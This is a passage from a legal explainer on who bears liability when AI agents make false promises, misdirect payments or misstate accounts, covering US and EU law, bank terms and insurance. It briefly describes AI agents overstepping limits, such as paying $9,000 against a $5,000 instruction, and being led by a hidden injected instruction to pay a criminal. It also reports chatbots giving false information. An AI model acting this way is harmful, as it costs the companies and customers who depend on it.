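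The act leaves most disputes about mistakes to ordinary contract law, under which a buyer who knows that a price is a mistake often can't enforce it. But an individual customer who types 100 instead of 10 when dealing with a company's agent can cancel under the act if the agent offered no chance to correct the error and the customer acts promptly. A company has no such right when its own agent makes the mistake. New York hasn't adopted the act, but Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* points out that a federal law on electronic signatures and the commercial code also apply to these transactions.

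The best-known decision about a promise made by an AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. It linked to a page with the opposite rule, that passengers could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

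The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found the airline responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$812.02, which covered the C$650.88 difference between the price paid and the discounted price, plus interest and fees.

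This ruling is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a lack of reasonable care, so a company that had tested its agent thoroughly might have a better defense. The airline relied on its contract terms but never produced them. If a business customer's contract allows price changes only with a manager's signature, the customer would find it harder to enforce an agent's promise of a $100 credit.

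The Regional Court of Munich has since reached a similar result. On June 9, 2026, it held Google directly liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). Google had argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google’s business activities" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*).

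Under a California statute in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors.

Both rulings concern false statements, and neither involves an agent that sent a payment or posted an entry. They make it unlikely that a company could blame its agent for a wrong invoice, but they don't settle who pays when money goes to a criminal.

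### Paying a criminal

If an agent acts on a forged email and sends $4,750 to a criminal's account, the company generally still owes the supplier $4,750. US courts have sometimes shifted part of such a loss to a supplier whose carelessness let criminals use its email account. Otherwise, the company's best chance of recovering the money is often through its bank, whose duty to refund it depends on whether the payment was authorized.

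For wires and many other transfers from US business accounts, the commercial code gives the bank two ways to hold the customer to a payment, both set out in the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders*. An order counts as authorized if the customer authorized it or is bound by it under the law of agency. An order can also bind the customer "whether or not authorized" if the bank and the customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank followed it in good faith.

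Traditional agency law deals with people who act for others, so it doesn't fit software well. This may not matter much, because an agent that pays with the login the company gave it will normally pass the security procedure.

In the EU, a payment is authorized if the payer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day. A business may have agreed to less protection, since its contract can change who must prove authorization and how long the business has to report a problem.

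Nobody wrote these rules with AI agents in mind, but they would probably give these results:

| What happened | US business account | EU business account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent believed a forged email | Authorized, so no refund | Authorized, so usually no refund |
| The agent broke a limit that only its own instructions contain | The payment usually binds the company | The payment probably binds the company |
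| The agent broke a limit that the bank had agreed to enforce | The company has a good claim | The company has a good claim |
| A thief used the agent's stolen login | The payment often binds the company | Unauthorized, so usually a refund unless the company was grossly negligent |
| A hidden instruction made the agent pay | Unsettled, but the bank has the stronger argument | Unsettled |

The second and third rows give a company a good reason to set its payment limits at the bank as well as in the harness. In the US, a bank can rely on a security procedure only if it also followed the customer's written instructions about which orders to accept. If an agent with a $5,000 limit in its prompt sends $9,000, the bank sees only a valid order. If the bank had agreed to reject orders above $5,000, it would have trouble making the company bear the loss.

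In the stolen-login case, a US company can still get a refund by proving that the thief didn't get access through its staff or systems. That would be difficult if the company kept the agent's password on its own server.

US consumers have stronger rights than businesses when a payment is unauthorized. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) explains that a rule called Regulation E can make banks liable for unauthorized transfers from consumer accounts, but doesn't cover business accounts. Even consumers may lose this protection when they use an agent. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, argues that a customer who gives someone a card or login may be liable for payments that person makes without permission, and that the same may apply to agents.

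Banks have started to write this view into their terms. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), in effect since November 24, the bank may treat requests through an outside AI tool "as if they came directly from you" and may also block such tools. Citibank's new terms treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if the agent has been hacked, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. California is examining whether terms like these are unfair, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Banks often use separate terms for larger businesses, so a company should check which agreement covers its accounts.

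A dispute may also depend on evidence that the bank doesn't have. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. A company disputing its agent's spending would likewise need its own record of what it authorized. Lawyers expect these questions to reach the courts, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

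A new EU payments regulation will change who is responsible in some cases. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* explains that a payment will count as unauthorized if a fraudster initiates or changes it, which would make the payment provider liable for the full amount. It is unclear whether this covers a payment that an agent makes because of a hidden instruction. The company could argue that the criminal who wrote the instruction initiated the payment, and the bank could reply that the company's own agent did.

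The regulation also introduces refunds for people tricked by criminals who pose as their bank. Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR Final Compromise Texts Published* describes this as a right for consumers, so a business couldn't use it. The refund also wouldn't cover a forged supplier email, because the criminal would be posing as the supplier, not the bank.

Businesses may gain more from the rules on checking names. Before a transfer, banks will have to compare the payee's name with the account number in cases that existing EU law doesn't cover, and a bank that fails to do so may have to pay compensation. A forged account in another name would then trigger a warning. If the agent ignored the warning and paid, the company would probably lose its claim, so the harness should stop any payment with a mismatch. According to Mondaq's reprint of the Arthur Cox article, most of the regulation applies 21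 months after it enters into force, and its rules on name checks apply after 27 months.

### Misstating the accounts

The software company whose agent overstated the year's revenue by $66,000, by counting every annual subscription as revenue at once, pays first to correct its books and perhaps for extra audit work. A lender that relied on the inflated figure may also lose money. The lender would normally claim against the company, since it has no contract with the agent's vendor.

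The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company with securities registered in the US personally answerable for its annual and quarterly reports. Under section 302, they must certify that, to their knowledge, each report contains no material misstatement, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls, and that they have evaluated whether its controls over disclosure work. Under section 906, an executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the false certification was willful.

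An honest executive doesn't commit a crime just because an agent posted a wrong entry. But an executive who has never asked how the company would catch such an entry has little basis for the statements about controls. Switching off human approval doesn't transfer responsibility for those statements to the vendor or to the employee who set up the agent.

Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor must also test these controls and give an opinion on them. Under the US auditing standard, a company has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls won't prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. So a company might have to report a material weakness even if every entry its agent posted was correct.

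The auditor checks whether each important control is well designed and worked during the year. For a fixed rule, the auditor can try a few cases and confirm that nobody has changed the program. That isn't enough for an agent, because its answers can vary from run to run and its vendor may update the model midyear.

An error-free sample of 25 entries is still consistent with an error rate of up to 11%, so the auditor will probably get better evidence from the controls around the agent. These include fixed checks that block bad entries, approval of changes to the agent's instructions, and independent reconciliations. Investors can sometimes sue an auditor who did this work badly, but a clean audit opinion doesn't relieve the executives of their own duties.

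Private companies are mostly exempt from Sarbanes-Oxley, but their directors are generally still responsible for the accounts. Tax authorities can also fine the company for an incorrect return, no matter what software prepared it.

### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight?

The EU AI Act doesn't require a person to oversee an ordinary bookkeeping agent. Its human-oversight rules are among the obligations for high-risk systems, as Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* explains. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose listed in the act's Annex III, with some exceptions, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) names employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the listed uses. Recording bills, matching payments and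 closing the books are not on the list.

An agent could still fall into one of these categories if a company gives it more to do. The credit category covers judging whether individual people are creditworthy, so it could include an agent that decides which private customers may pay later. It doesn't cover credit checks on companies or the detection of financial fraud. An agent that uses billing records to evaluate employees could fall under the employment category.

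The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them:

| Date | What applies | Effect on a bookkeeping agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2, 2026 | Most transparency duties | Customers who deal with the agent may have a right to know that it is AI |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for uses in Annex III | None, unless the agent performs a listed use |
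| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for regulated products | None |

The delay didn't change the general date for the transparency duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The regulation also weakened the duty to train staff, a duty that covers all AI systems. Companies must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

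### What vendors and insurers pay

A company that has lost money may try to recover it from the vendor, but contracts for business software usually leave most of the risk with the customer. They commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, and make the customer responsible for checking the output. If a company pays $12,000 a year for an agent that sends $50,000 to a criminal, it would bear at least $38,000 of the loss under such a limit. To recover even the $12,000, it has to show that the vendor broke the contract, which is harder if the vendor instructed customers to review each payment and the company had turned that review off.

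The vendor typically has a similar contract with the model's developer, so it can't easily pass on a large claim either. A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher limit for wrongful payments, advance notice of model changes and access to the logs it would need to prove a claim. A small customer usually has to accept the standard terms.

A company can't use the EU's new product liability rules to recover a misdirected payment. The rules cover software placed on the market after December 8, 2026, but they compensate individual people for harm such as injury or damaged property.

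Insurance may cover some of the rest, depending on the mistake. Crime insurance is most relevant to a fraudulent payment, cyber insurance to a hacked login, and directors' and officers' insurance to lawsuits over misstated accounts. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would seldom pay for these. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, has also offered them optional exclusions for generative AI since January 2026. A few insurers, including Munich Re, sell cover for AI that performs worse than promised.

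Crime insurance policies often cover payments made because of a forged message, but with a lower limit than for other theft. Some insurers also require the company to confirm any change of bank details by phone. Many policies describe this fraud as a criminal deceiving an employee, so they may not cover a payment made by an agent that was deceived. Before a company lets an agent pay without approval, it should get its insurer to confirm in writing that the policy covers a payment no employee saw.
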